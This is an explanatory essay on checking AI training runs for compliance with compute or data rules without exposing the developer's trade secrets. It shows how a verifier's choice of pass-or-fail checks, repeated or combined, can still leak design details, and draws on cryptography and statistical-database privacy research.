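# How a verifier's choice of compliance checks can reveal an AI developer's secrets

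## How an AI training run can be checked without showing its secrets

International agreements and some domestic laws may eventually limit how developers train AI models. A rule could cap the computing power used to train a single model, or forbid certain kinds of training data. Such a rule does little good unless others can check whether developers follow it, but the records needed to check are also the developers' trade secrets. Researchers in *verification*, the checking of compliance with an agreement, have therefore looked for ways to confirm that a training run followed the rules without revealing the details of the run.

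The usual method is to have a computer that both sides trust read the secret records and release only a result, normally "pass" or "fail". How well this protects the developer depends on which program the computer runs. A program could test for a design secret instead of a breach of the agreement, and its "pass" or "fail" could then reveal something about the design.

The names for the two sides of a check come from cryptography. The *prover* is the company or state whose training run is being checked. The *verifier* is the party that wants to know whether the prover complied, such as a regulator, a rival government or an international body. Arms control texts call the verifier's staff inspectors. Shavit (2023) proposed an influential design for such a check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Harack, Trager and colleagues credit it in *Verification for International AI Governance*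 as the main inspiration for much of their own work.

Shavit assumes a prover that might gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The rules he has in mind concern the total computing power used in training, whether the training text includes code for cyberattacks, the share of training that used reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for good outputs), or the finished model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

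### One check from start to finish

Training adjusts a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps as the network processes data. Shavit requires the prover to keep a *training transcript*, which contains the run's code and settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved during training. The settings include everything needed to repeat the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) lists among them the choice of model, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and the random seeds.

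The prover at first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard algorithm computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A prover who gives the verifier a hash has therefore committed to the file without showing it and cannot substitute another later. The file stays secret only if nobody can guess its contents. If a prover hashed a four-digit number, the verifier could hash every four-digit number until one matched, so a careful prover adds a long random string before hashing anything so short.

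A second set of hashes comes from the chips. In Shavit's design, each AI chip runs firmware, low-level software signed by the chipmaker, that freezes the chip at random moments and hashes the piece of the network's weights in its memory. The firmware then stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

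The prover periodically reports these chip hashes, each with the hashes of the transcript that is supposed to account for it. The verifier physically inspects a random sample of chips to confirm that their logs match the report and that nobody has tampered with the logging. If the run is large, the sample can be a small share of the prover's chips. Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 high-end chips, about 3,000 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching, within a month, a forbidden run the size of Google's PaLM model.

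The verifier now chooses which stretches of the transcript to test and which other parts it needs to judge compliance. At this point it holds little more than a list of hashes. To pick out suspicious stretches, it may also need to know how far the weights moved between one saved copy and the next. Shavit suggests that the prover could prove those distances cryptographically.

The prover reveals the transcript only in the next step, inside what Shavit calls a *trusted cluster*. This is a small group of chips that both parties trust, with no outside connection (an "air gap") and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes and the prover supplies the files. The cluster hashes the files and checks that the results match the verifier's hashes. It then loads one saved copy of the weights, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data and settings, and compares the outcome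 with the hashed and logged evidence from the chip. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same training steps drift slightly apart, so the comparison allows a small margin of error. The cluster outputs "passed" if every test succeeds and "failed" otherwise. A failure leads to an investigation.

A verifier repeats only a few stretches of a run because repeating all of it would take as much computing power as the original. A government that routinely repeated whole runs would need as much computing power as all its developers combined. Choi and colleagues found that a set of less demanding statistical tests, with a little repetition where needed, could add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing power a run uses. They tried the tests on small language models and assumed a verifier who sees the secret data and keeps it safe. They left confidentiality to later work, so their figure does not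 include the trusted cluster.

All of this establishes only that the transcript is genuine. The cluster runs further programs on the same transcript to determine whether the prover kept the rules. One might add up the training compute, and another might test the finished model. Shavit says much less about these programs than about authenticating the transcript.

### Why each side can trust the machine

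Both sides need to trust the machine, because the prover loads its most valuable data into it and the verifier accepts a one-word answer from it. Shavit's design relies largely on physical safeguards. A neutral third party runs the cluster, or the two sides oversee it jointly, and the prover checks that the machine cannot communicate or retain data. Harack and colleagues also want a neutral data centre, but they add cryptographic features that some AI chips already have.

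One way to check a training run without showing its secrets is *attestation*. A chip with its own private key can use it to sign a record of exactly which code it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature remotely and tell if someone has altered the code.

*Confidential computing* builds on attestation. The chip processes data inside a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. Two parties can each check which code will process their secret material before loading it, and both see only the result.

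In principle, the two sides would not need a shared machine if the prover supplied a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a mathematical proof that a statement about hidden data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The verifier can check it without trusting the prover's computers. However, Shavit judged the technique too slow for long sequences of training steps on networks with billions of weights, and Harack and colleagues still called the computational burden enormous.

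None of these protections is complete. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia does not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which is one reason they want inspectors and continuous monitoring around the hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things still to be built, and warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies on which verification would rely. Even if the engineering succeeds, and the cluster runs exactly the code both sides expect and releases only the result, the verifier's choice of checks can still reveal the developer's secrets.

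### What the prover wants to keep

Shavit counts the model's weights, training data and settings as the developer's confidential information, and Baker and colleagues add code. The weights are the most obvious target for a thief, since whoever copies them has the model. But they are the hardest to extract through a pass-or-fail result, because there are billions of them. A design choice is far smaller, often a single number or a yes or no, though some took the developer a lot of work to get right.

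Developers often guard the *hidden width* of their models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers represent each token as a list of numbers. The hidden width is the length of that list. A wider network can hold more information about each token, but each training step takes more computation. The number of layers, which is how many times the network transforms the list, involves a similar trade-off. Developers also guard their training methods and their data mix, such as the shares of web pages and computer code in the training text. Harack and colleagues think the code of the training algorithm may be the most sensitive item, because it contains many of the prover's discoveries.

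A rival would want these facts mainly because they are expensive to find out. Training a full-size model ten times to find the best width would be too expensive for any developer, so developers run many smaller experiments and extrapolate. A rival who learns the answer can skip some of those experiments, or may discover that an approach it had abandoned was worth pursuing.

The facts also combine. In a conventional language model with hidden width *d* and *L* layers, the number of weights *N* is roughly

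$$N \approx 12 \, L \, d^2,$$

and the total training compute *C*, in arithmetic operations, is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens *D*:

$$C \approx 6 \, N D.$$

For a network with a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, the first formula gives about 64 billion weights. If the rival also knows that the run used 10²⁵ operations, the second formula gives about 26 trillion tokens of training data. Many recent designs depart from these formulas, sometimes by a lot, but a rival who knows the general type of network can adjust them. A width that looks harmless by itself therefore helps a rival estimate the model's size and how much data it was trained on.

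### Two questions on the same machine

A compliance program of the kind that runs in the trusted cluster is a *predicate*: a yes-or-no question, written as code, that the verifier puts to the prover's confidential records. Its output, the only thing the verifier sees, is the *verdict*. Many predicates work by comparing a confidential quantity with a fixed number, the *threshold*. Here are two of them:

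```
training_compute(transcript) <= 10^25
hidden_width(transcript) > 8192
```

An agreement to limit training compute would call for a test like the first, but the second is irrelevant to such an agreement. For both tests, the prover would supply the same transcript, the cluster would match it against the same hashes, and the program would release only a "pass" or "fail". The verifier would learn from the first result whether the prover kept its promise, and from the second something about the design of the prover's model.

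The security tools work equally well in both cases. The hashes guarantee that the transcript is genuine, which makes the answer about the width more reliable. The air gap and confidential computing hold back everything except the output, but here the output itself reveals the secret. Attestation confirms that the program about the width is the one that ran. A zero-knowledge proof would not prevent the leak either. It would prove to the verifier only that the hidden width exceeds 8,192, but that is all a verifier who asked that question wanted to know.

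Shavit discusses this point only briefly. He writes that once the transcript has proved genuine, the verifier can "compute any functions of the training transcript" that would determine compliance with the agreed rules, and he concludes that the prover has disclosed no sensitive information. That conclusion follows if the rules require every function computed and none of them reveals anything valuable, but nothing inside the cluster enforces either condition. Both depend on who writes the programs and what the prover has agreed to let them compute.

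Keeping the hidden width from the programs would also disable the legitimate check, because a program that calculates training compute from the transcript needs the number of operations per token, which depends partly on the hidden width. Forbidding all questions about settings would not work either, since some of Shavit's own examples are rules about settings. A treaty might well restrict the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, which is also the kind of detail a developer would rather not reveal. Whether a question is fair depends on the agreement and can't be determined from the data alone.

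Harack and colleagues recognize that verifying a prover's training algorithms can reveal its secrets. If the verifier tests whether the prover's code uses a certain algorithm, it learns something about how the prover does machine learning from a single run, and it could learn quite a bit from a suite of such tests. They propose letting the prover read each test and refuse any that would give away important secrets. But they concede that the verifier has reasons to keep some of its code hidden, because a prover who has read a test can write a program that evades it.

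Shavit compares verification to a financial audit, in which a party that refuses to cooperate gives grounds for suspicion. On that view, a prover who refuses to answer the question about hidden width looks much like one who refuses to answer the question about compute, unless the two sides agreed beforehand which questions the verifier may ask.

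## What a verifier can learn by choosing the question

If a verifier can write its own predicate about the hidden width, how much it learns depends on the threshold it picks. It learns nothing by asking whether the width is above 100, because nobody builds a large language model that represents each token with fewer than 100 numbers. If it is unsure whether the width is above 8,192, it learns something by asking that instead.

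### How much one verdict is worth

Information theory measures what the verifier learns in *bits*. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Suppose the verifier thinks, before the check, that the answer will be "yes" with probability *p*. The verdict is then worth, on average,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

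bits. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, calls this the binary entropy function.

If the threshold sits at the middle of the verifier's guesses, half of the plausible widths lie above it, so *p* is 0.5 and the verdict is worth 1 bit. No yes-or-no answer can be worth more than that on average. If the verifier thinks that only 2 per cent of plausible runs would cross the threshold, the verdict is worth much less:

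$$H(0.02) \approx 0.02 \times 5.64 + 0.98 \times 0.03 \approx 0.14.$$

The verifier does not have to place the threshold very accurately. A threshold that 25 per cent of plausible runs would cross still yields 0.81 bit of information, and one that 10 per cent would cross yields 0.47 bit.

The low figure for the 2 per cent threshold is an average of two different outcomes. Usually the run does not cross the threshold, and the verifier can rule out almost nothing. When a run does cross it, the verifier can rule out 98 per cent of the possibilities and gains 5.6 bits of information. The difference matters to the prover, who knows its own width and so knows which answer the verifier will get.

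Macdonald and Kemp (2018) address a similar difficulty in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*. A warhead's owner may want to prove to an inspector that the warhead is genuine without disclosing its design. Macdonald and Kemp point out that the usual entropy calculation assumes the inspector's initial beliefs are correct, in which case the owner would have no secret left to protect. They instead measure how much closer a result brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. If the verdict is always accurate, this measure equals log₂(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability the inspector had assigned to that verdict beforehand.

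A developer with an unusual design can therefore reveal more by answering a question than the entropy formula suggests. It also has to guess *q*, because it cannot see what the verifier believes. Macdonald and Kemp show that the developer can calculate a minimum for what the verifier will learn on average, but no general maximum exists.

### Finding the width in eight questions

Suppose the true hidden width is 12,288 and the verifier wants to learn it exactly. The verifier assumes that the width is a multiple of 128, because chips handle such sizes efficiently, and that it lies between 1,024 and 32,768. That leaves 249 candidates, and the verifier has no reason to favour any of them.

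The verifier's best move is to put each threshold as near as possible to the middle of the remaining candidates, so that either answer removes about half of them:

| Question | Is the width above… | Verdict | Candidates left | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,896 | no | 125 | 1,024 to 16,896 |
| 2 | 8,960 | yes | 62 | 9,088 to 16,896 |
| 3 | 12,928 | no | 31 | 9,088 to 12,928 |
| 4 | 11,008 | yes | 15 | 11,136 to 12,928 |
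| 5 | 12,032 | yes | 7 | 12,160 to 12,928 |
| 6 | 12,544 | no | 4 | 12,160 to 12,544 |
| 7 | 12,288 | no | 2 | 12,160 to 12,288 |
| 8 | 12,160 | yes | 1 | 12,288 |

Eight yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the secret, whichever of the 249 candidates is the true one, because eight answers can come out in 2⁸ = 256 different ways and each candidate can have its own pattern. Seven answers allow only 128 patterns. The number of questions grows slowly with the number of candidates. If there were a hundred times as many candidates, the verifier would need only seven more questions.

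A real verifier would probably need fewer than eight questions, because it would consider some candidates more likely than others. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) restates the classical result that the best strategy for finding a hidden value needs, on average, between *H* and *H* + 1 yes-or-no questions, where *H* is the entropy of the questioner's beliefs about the value. If the verifier gives a total probability of 80 per cent to five popular widths and spreads the other 20 per cent evenly over the remaining 244, the entropy is about 4.2 bits, so it needs between 4.2 and 5.2 questions on average.

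Restricting the verifier to simple questions would hardly slow it down. *Twenty (simple) questions*, a 2016 paper, proves that a questioner who may ask only "is it above or below *c*?" and "is it equal to *c*?" can find the value in at most *H* + 1 questions on average, whatever its prior beliefs. An occasional wrong answer would not protect the prover for long either. By Dagan and colleagues' formula, a verifier allowing for one false answer would need roughly three extra questions to find the right one among 249 equally likely widths.

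A program could plan the verifier's search. In *McFIL*, Zinkus, Cao and Green (2023) built one that reads a description of a function and works out which inputs a dishonest participant should submit to learn the most about another participant's secret. They tried it on a classic puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. A dishonest millionaire can enter a false fortune and learn whether the other's wealth is above or below that figure.

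Zinkus and colleagues did not tell the program how to search, but it rediscovered approximately the halving method. It recovered a 64-bit number in about three minutes, using 85 questions on average, where a perfect search would need 64. This would work even if every run of the underlying protocol were perfectly secure, because the program used only the answers that the protocol was designed to give.

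The same experiments show that some functions reveal less. When a function compared a salary with an average, the program found roughly the upper half of the salary's digits. When a function reported only which range a result fell into, the program could narrow the secret down only to that range. In the auction Denmark uses to trade sugar beet contracts, the program recovered the bids at very high and very low prices but missed some near the likely market price.

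### Eight questions fixed in advance

In the table's search, the verifier sees each verdict before it chooses the next threshold. Making the verifier submit all its questions in one batch is a possible defence, but eight questions are still enough if they can take any form.

The verifier numbers the candidate widths from 0 to 248, with 1,024 as number 0. The true width, 12,288, is then number 88, or 01011000 in eight binary digits. Each of the eight questions reveals one digit. The leftmost digit is 1 for candidates 128 and above, so the first question is whether the width is at least 17,408. The next digit is 1 if the width is between 9,216 and 17,280, or is at least 25,600. The last digit is 1 if the width is not a multiple of 256.

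For a width of 12,288, the verdicts are "yes" for the digits worth 64, 16 and 8, and "no" for the others. The verifier adds these to get 88 and calculates 1,024 + 88 × 128 = 12,288. No question depends on the answer to another. Lecture slides from the University of Liège present the method as a game called "Sixty-three", in which six fixed questions find any whole number from 0 to 63. Each answer gives one binary digit and exactly one bit of information.

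Making the verifier submit all its questions together protects the prover if the verifier may ask only "above *N*?" questions. Eight thresholds fixed in advance divide the 249 candidate widths into nine groups, so the verifier can only narrow the width to a group of about 28. To be sure of finding the exact width, it would need 248 thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring candidates. Each rule fails alone, but together they work quite well.

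The question about multiples of 256 shows why the form of a question matters. It looks like a dull technical detail, so a prover who read it by itself might see no harm in answering. A verifier could also disguise such a question in its code.

### One bit about something important

The number of bits leaked does not measure the harm done. A rival that learns a model's hidden width is above 16,896 gains one bit and still has more than a hundred widths to consider. Learning that a leading developer uses a training method everyone else has abandoned also gives the rival only one bit, but it may lead the rival to change its whole research programme.

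Macdonald and Kemp allow for this by letting a warhead's owner assign a weight to each secret property. They then add up the weighted leaks to compare inspection methods. They expect the owner to keep the weights secret too, because the weights would show an adversary what the owner most wants to protect. An AI developer would have the same problem if it had to say which questions it objected to most.

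One bit can also confirm a guess about many facts at once. Suppose a rival government acts as verifier and has obtained a document that seems to describe the prover's latest model. It could submit this predicate:

```
hidden_width(transcript) == 12288
  and layers(transcript) == 80
  and rl_percent(transcript) == 15
```

The last line refers to the share of training that used reinforcement learning. Without the document, the verifier might have had to consider 249 widths, 128 possible numbers of layers and 101 whole percentages, or about 3.2 million combinations. Finding the right one would take up to 22 yes-or-no questions, but with the document the verifier needs only one. If it thought the document had an even chance of being genuine, the verdict gives it exactly one bit, and the other 21 or so came from the document. But until the verdict came back, the verifier could not have risked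 an expensive training run on the document's figures.

Cryptographers have designed tests that disclose only whether a guess is right. Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, use one in a digital version of the Red Cross emblem, which marks the computers of hospitals and other protected bodies so that attackers leave them alone. The protected machine holds a secret value, and the party checking the emblem supplies a guess and learns only whether it matches. This protects the secret well if nobody could guess it, but when the checker already has a good idea of the answer, as with the leaked document, a match reveals the whole secret.

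Testing guesses is slow without a good lead. The Liège slides illustrate this with a game in which a player looks for a submarine hidden in one square of a grid of 64. The first shot has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting. A hit gives 6 bits of information and a miss about 0.02, so the shot gives 0.12 bits on average. A verifier who asked whether the width was exactly 12,288, when 249 widths were equally likely, would expect to learn 0.04 bits. A prover should therefore worry most about guess-testing questions if something about its design has already leaked.

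### A cheating party's one free question

Cryptographers have studied what happens when a dishonest party can get the answer to one question of its choice. They study this in *secure two-party computation*, where two people, Alice and Bob, calculate a result from their private inputs without showing those inputs to each other. In the standard method, Alice encrypts the program that does the calculation, and Bob runs the encrypted program without seeing her input. This works if Alice is honest, but she could encrypt a different program from the one they agreed on, and Bob could not easily tell.

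One remedy is for Alice to send many encrypted copies of the program and let Bob open some of them to check that they are correct, but this takes a lot of computation. *Efficiency Tradeoffs for Malicious Two-Party Computation* (Mohassel and Franklin, 2006) proposed a method that takes less, now known as *dual execution*. Alice and Bob do the calculation twice, with Alice encrypting the program the first time and Bob the second. A separate secure protocol then compares the two results and reveals only whether they match. If they don't, both parties stop, and the honest one knows that the other has cheated.

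The information leaks through the comparison. Suppose Alice's input is a hidden width and Bob wants to know whether it is above 8,192. He encrypts a program that gives the correct result for any width up to 8,192 and a wrong result for anything larger. When the protocol compares the results, a match means the width is at most 8,192, and a mismatch means it is larger. By changing which inputs produce a wrong result, Bob can ask a different question.

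Huang, Katz and Evans (2012), in *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols*, formally defined this leak. They imagine a trusted party that receives both inputs and returns the agreed result. A cheating participant may also choose any yes-or-no function of the inputs and learn its value from the trusted party. A protocol meets the definition if a cheater can learn no more from it than from this imaginary trusted party. Huang and colleagues proved that dual execution meets the definition under standard cryptographic assumptions.

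The imaginary trusted party answers the cheater's question much as Shavit's trusted cluster would answer a verifier who could write the predicates. The proof guarantees that the cheater learns at most one extra bit per run, but it doesn't limit which bit, so the cheater can pick the most valuable one.

Many designers accept the one-bit leak because it saves a lot of computation. Mohassel and Franklin count 2,184 encryptions to compare two 32-bit numbers with dual execution. The least demanding method they count that gives full protection takes 43,530 to keep the chance of undetected cheating to 1 in 1,000. *Going Beyond Dual Execution* (Hazay, shelat and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) extends the one-bit approach to more than two parties.

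*Decentralized Certificate Authorities* (2017) uses dual execution in a system for jointly issuing the certificates that authenticate websites. A certificate authority's main secret is its signing key, a very long random number. Learning one bit of the key halves the number of possibilities, which still leaves far too many to try. A one-bit limit protects a developer's design choices far less, because they are much easier to guess.

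Mohassel and Franklin's definition is broader than Huang and colleagues'. It allows a leak of any fixed number of bits and requires the cheater's function to come from a specified family. If the family includes every possible function, the cheater can ask any question. A smaller family protects the honest party better, even if the number of bits stays the same. Kolesnikov, Mohassel and colleagues (2015) took this approach, modifying dual execution to greatly restrict the questions a cheater can ask. An agreement that listed the permitted predicates would restrict a verifier in much the same way.

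Dual execution also deters cheating, because a mismatch exposes the cheater. Huang and colleagues point out that to learn the most, a cheater must divide the other party's possible inputs into two equally likely halves, which gives it a 1 in 2 chance of being caught. A cheater who makes the computation go wrong on only 2 per cent of the inputs has a 2 per cent chance of being caught but expects to learn only 0.14 bit. The safest cheat is to make it go wrong on a single input, which exposes the cheater only if the other party holds that input and otherwise reveals almost nothing.

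### What holds a verifier back

In the trusted cluster, the verifier submits its predicate openly, and no comparison exposes it. But a "fail" has consequences. Shavit notes that regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties on organisations they catch breaking the rules, and between states a "fail" amounts to an accusation of breaking an agreement. Suppose the verifier had presented each question in the search for 12,288 as a limit on width, with "fail" for any width above it. The eight checks would have produced four fails, and the verifier would have had to explain why it was testing four different limits that nobody had agreed to.

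A verifier who wants to avoid such arguments will choose checks that the prover almost certainly passes, and these reveal little on average. The verifier can still use one to test a guess at little risk, as a cheater can in dual execution. For example, a check that fails only when the model's width is exactly 12,288 will nearly always pass, and the verifier has to explain it only if the guess is right.

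This restraint works only if a "yes" counts as a violation. Shavit also considers rules that only require developers to report large training runs, so that regulators know about new capabilities. A regulator that penalizes neither answer can choose its thresholds as freely as the verifier in the table.

The prover can also refuse to answer. States can do this more easily than companies, and have done so. According to Macdonald and Kemp, concern about leaking information has prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. This protects the secrets but leaves the other side unable to check the warheads.

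A refusal can itself reveal information. If a developer allows the question "is the width above 8,960?" but refuses "is it above 12,032?", the verifier may well suspect that the width is close to 12,032. To avoid this, the developer has to decide which kinds of question to refuse without considering what its answers would be.

Checking a training run against a threshold fixed by law or treaty reveals little if the threshold is far from the values the verifier considers plausible. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier knows that the prover has too few chips to have performed more than 10²⁴. The verifier already expects the verdict to be "pass", so it will learn almost nothing about the size of the run. Repeating the same check on the same run reveals nothing more, though comparing the verdicts of different checks may.

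A limit usually has an effect only when some developers would like to exceed it, however, and for those developers the verdict is much harder to predict. It may also carry information about more than compute. For a conventional language model, the two formulas for model size and training compute combine into

$$C \approx 72 \, L \, d^2 D.$$

Suppose the verifier already knows that the model has 80 layers (*L*) and that the developer trained it on 26 trillion tokens (*D*). A run of 10²⁵ operations then corresponds to a width *d* of about 8,200. If the prover passes the check, the model's width is probably below that figure, and if it fails, the width is probably above it. Asking the agreed question about compute is now nearly the same as asking whether the width exceeds 8,192, and the prover cannot refuse to answer without breaking the agreement.

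## What repeated and slightly changed checks reveal

An agreement on AI will probably need more than one check. Baker and colleagues analyse over 20 mechanisms for verifying compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a trusted data centre could confirm a model's architecture, its evaluation results and "effectively all other information about the workload", releasing only concise answers. Each answer may be harmless, and the verifier may be entitled to it, but the verifier keeps all the answers and can combine them to learn something the prover never agreed to reveal.

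### Subtracting one check from another

Suppose a treaty limits the total compute of a training run to 1.00 × 10²⁶ operations. A separate law requires developers to report any model whose *pre-training* took more than 0.95 × 10²⁶. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The later stages, including reinforcement learning, make up *post-training*. A prover passes the treaty check, and the second check finds that its model is large enough to report. The verifier now has two inequalities:

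$$\text{pre} + \text{post} \le 1.00 \times 10^{26}, \qquad \text{pre} > 0.95 \times 10^{26},$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{post} < 0.05 \times 10^{26}.$$

Post-training therefore took less than 5 per cent of the run, although neither rule mentions post-training. That figure would be useful to a rival deciding how much to spend on reinforcement learning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists the amount of reinforcement learning among the facts that a company could choose to attest to when it releases a model, but this developer did not choose to disclose it.

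Not every pair of verdicts reveals something about post-training:

| Total within 1.00 × 10²⁶? | Pre-training above 0.95 × 10²⁶? | Compute used after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | below 0.05 × 10²⁶ |
| yes | no | anything up to 1.00 × 10²⁶ |
| no | yes | no limit either way |
| no | no | above 0.05 × 10²⁶ |

More checks narrow the range. If four verdicts show that the total is between 0.98 and 1.00 × 10²⁶ and that pre-training took between 0.94 and 0.95 × 10²⁶, then post-training took between 0.03 and 0.06 × 10²⁶.

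Checking a training run against two versions of the same rule can also reveal a secret. Some developers use one model to write training text for another, and one country might count the compute used to write that text while a second does not. If a run is under 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations by the second country's definition but over 1.2 × 10²⁶ by the first's, anyone who sees both results can tell that the developer used more than 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations to write synthetic text.

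### The same check on different days

Repeating a check on a finished run reveals nothing new, but a run in progress changes from day to day. Suppose a law requires extra safety tests once a run passes 10²⁶ operations, and the verifier checks every week whether it has. The answer is "no" on day 63 and "yes" on day 70. The run had used at most 10²⁶ operations in 63 days and more than that in 70, so if its pace was steady, the developer was training at a speed between

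$$\frac{10^{26}}{70} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{24} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^{26}}{63} \approx 1.59 \times 10^{24}$$

operations a day.

That speed is useful to a rival who also knows the size of the data centre. If inspectors have counted 60,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer is getting between 28 and 31 per cent of that peak. Developers put a lot of engineering into raising that percentage.

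The predicate and its threshold never changed, so all the information came from the date on which the verdict flipped. In a year of weekly checks, the verdict can flip in any of 52 weeks or not at all, which makes 53 possible outcomes and up to 5.7 bits. Daily checks would be more precise. A flip between day 66 and day 67 puts the speed between 1.49 and 1.52 × 10²⁴. A verifier that already knew the rough speed could use just two checks if it could choose the days.

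*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* gives a simple example of the same effect. A program tests whether a person's birthday falls within the next seven days. On day 260 of the year, it covers days 260 to 266, and a week later it covers the following seven days. Anyone allowed to run it every week for a year will learn which week the birthday falls in.

### How to find Dodd's salary

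Computer scientists studied this problem in databases decades ago. A *statistical database* holds confidential records about individuals but answers only questions about groups, such as the average income in a town. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even harmless-looking statistics contain small traces of the records behind them, and that comparing enough of them can reveal facts about one person.

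*The Tracker*, a 1979 paper by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed that the obvious safeguard of refusing questions about very small groups hardly ever works. Its example is an invented university college with 12 employees. The database gives totals only for groups of 2 to 10 people. Without the upper limit, a questioner could subtract the total of 11 salaries from the total of all 12 to learn the remaining one.

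The questioner knows that an employee called Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to know her salary. A direct question would cover only one person, so the database would refuse it. The questioner instead asks for the total salary of all the women, which is $90,000 for five people, and then for the total salary of all the women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000 for four people. Dodd earns the difference, $15,000.

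Denning and colleagues call the second group a *tracker*. The two compute checks work in the same way. A rule that every check must cover at least a tenth of a training run would have allowed both, because one covered the whole run and the other about 95 per cent of it. Subtracting one result from the other left the small part that the developer wanted to protect.

This tracker works only for Dodd, but a *general tracker* works for anybody in the database. In the example, "men" is one:

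1. The men earn $104,000 in total and the women $90,000, so all 12 employees earn $194,000. The database would have refused to give that total directly.
2. The total for everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor is $119,000.
3. The total for everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor is $90,000, because Dodd is already among the women.
4. The last two totals add up to $209,000. They include everybody once and Dodd a second time, so subtracting $194,000 leaves her $15,000.

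Stricter limits on group size did not help much. When the database answered only about groups of 4 to 8 people, four questions using a pair of trackers still revealed that Dodd had given $50 to political causes. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits could ruin a database as a source of statistics without making it secure. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Schlörer that, if the categories are evenly filled, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups will serve as trackers.

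### Rebuilding a whole database

Trackers rely on exact answers, but adding a small random error to each answer is not enough to protect a database, as Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*. In their setting, a database stores one yes-or-no secret for each of *n* people and reports roughly how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". An attacker asks about many random groups, then searches for a list of *n* secrets that fits all the answers to within the error. A list that is wrong about many people would miss the reported count by more than the error for some of the groups. Any list that fits must therefore be right about nearly everybody, as long as the errors stay well below the square root of *n*.

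*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack of this kind on Diffix, a working system that blurs its counts and withholds very low ones. In further experiments on a simulated system, each search took less than four seconds on a personal laptop. In general, a database that answers too many questions too precisely cannot keep its records private. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives a textbook's name for this result, the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

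Audits are open to the same attack. *AuditLock* (2026) describes a way to test synthetic data against a confidential sample of real records, using tests chosen beforehand. It includes a proof that the protection fails if an auditor can reuse one sample without limit. The attacker needs to know whose records are in the sample, which is often public, and can then recover the sensitive entries from a long series of randomly weighted averages.

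A developer is better protected than a database against this attack, because each check releases only a verdict. Suppose a developer's rivals want to know which of 500 public text collections it trained on, and each collection is equally likely to be in or out. A count of how many collections from a random half of the list were in the training data would give about 5 bits of information. A verdict gives at most 1 bit, so the verifier would need at least 500 verdicts to be sure of the whole list, far more than any agreement is likely to allow. This limit does not protect secrets that fit into a few bits, such as the hidden width or the share of compute that went into post-training.

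### When a refusal gives the answer away

A database can keep track of what it has already disclosed instead of blurring its answers. In *query auditing*, a program called the auditor looks at each new question together with all the earlier answers and refuses it if the combination would expose a secret.

The auditor has to take account of what the questioner knows about the possible values. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four secret numbers:

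$$x + y + w = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1.$$

These sums have many solutions if the numbers can take any value, so they don't reveal any of the numbers. But if each number must be 0 or 1, the only solution is *x* = *y* = 0 and *w* = *z* = 1. Most settings of a training run are similarly restricted, because developers choose round numbers from a fairly short list.

An auditor can expose a secret by refusing to answer. Shmatikov gives an example by Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and its auditor must prevent anyone from learning any of them exactly. A questioner asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, say, the questioner would not know which of the three it was. An answer would let the questioner work out any of the three only if the largest were 5, because then all three would have to be 5. The questioner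 can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

The same thing can happen with the two compute checks. Suppose the prover installs an auditor that refuses any check whose verdict would show that post-training took less than 0.05 × 10²⁶ operations. The run has already passed the treaty check, and the verifier now asks whether pre-training took more than 0.95 × 10²⁶. The auditor allows the check if the answer is "no", which is harmless, but refuses it if the answer is "yes", so the verifier can read a refusal as a "yes".

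*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) solved this with an auditor that decides whether to refuse without looking at the secret data or the true answer to the new question. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The questioner has all of these too and could have run the same program to predict the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing. The auditor refuses if any data consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer reveal a secret.

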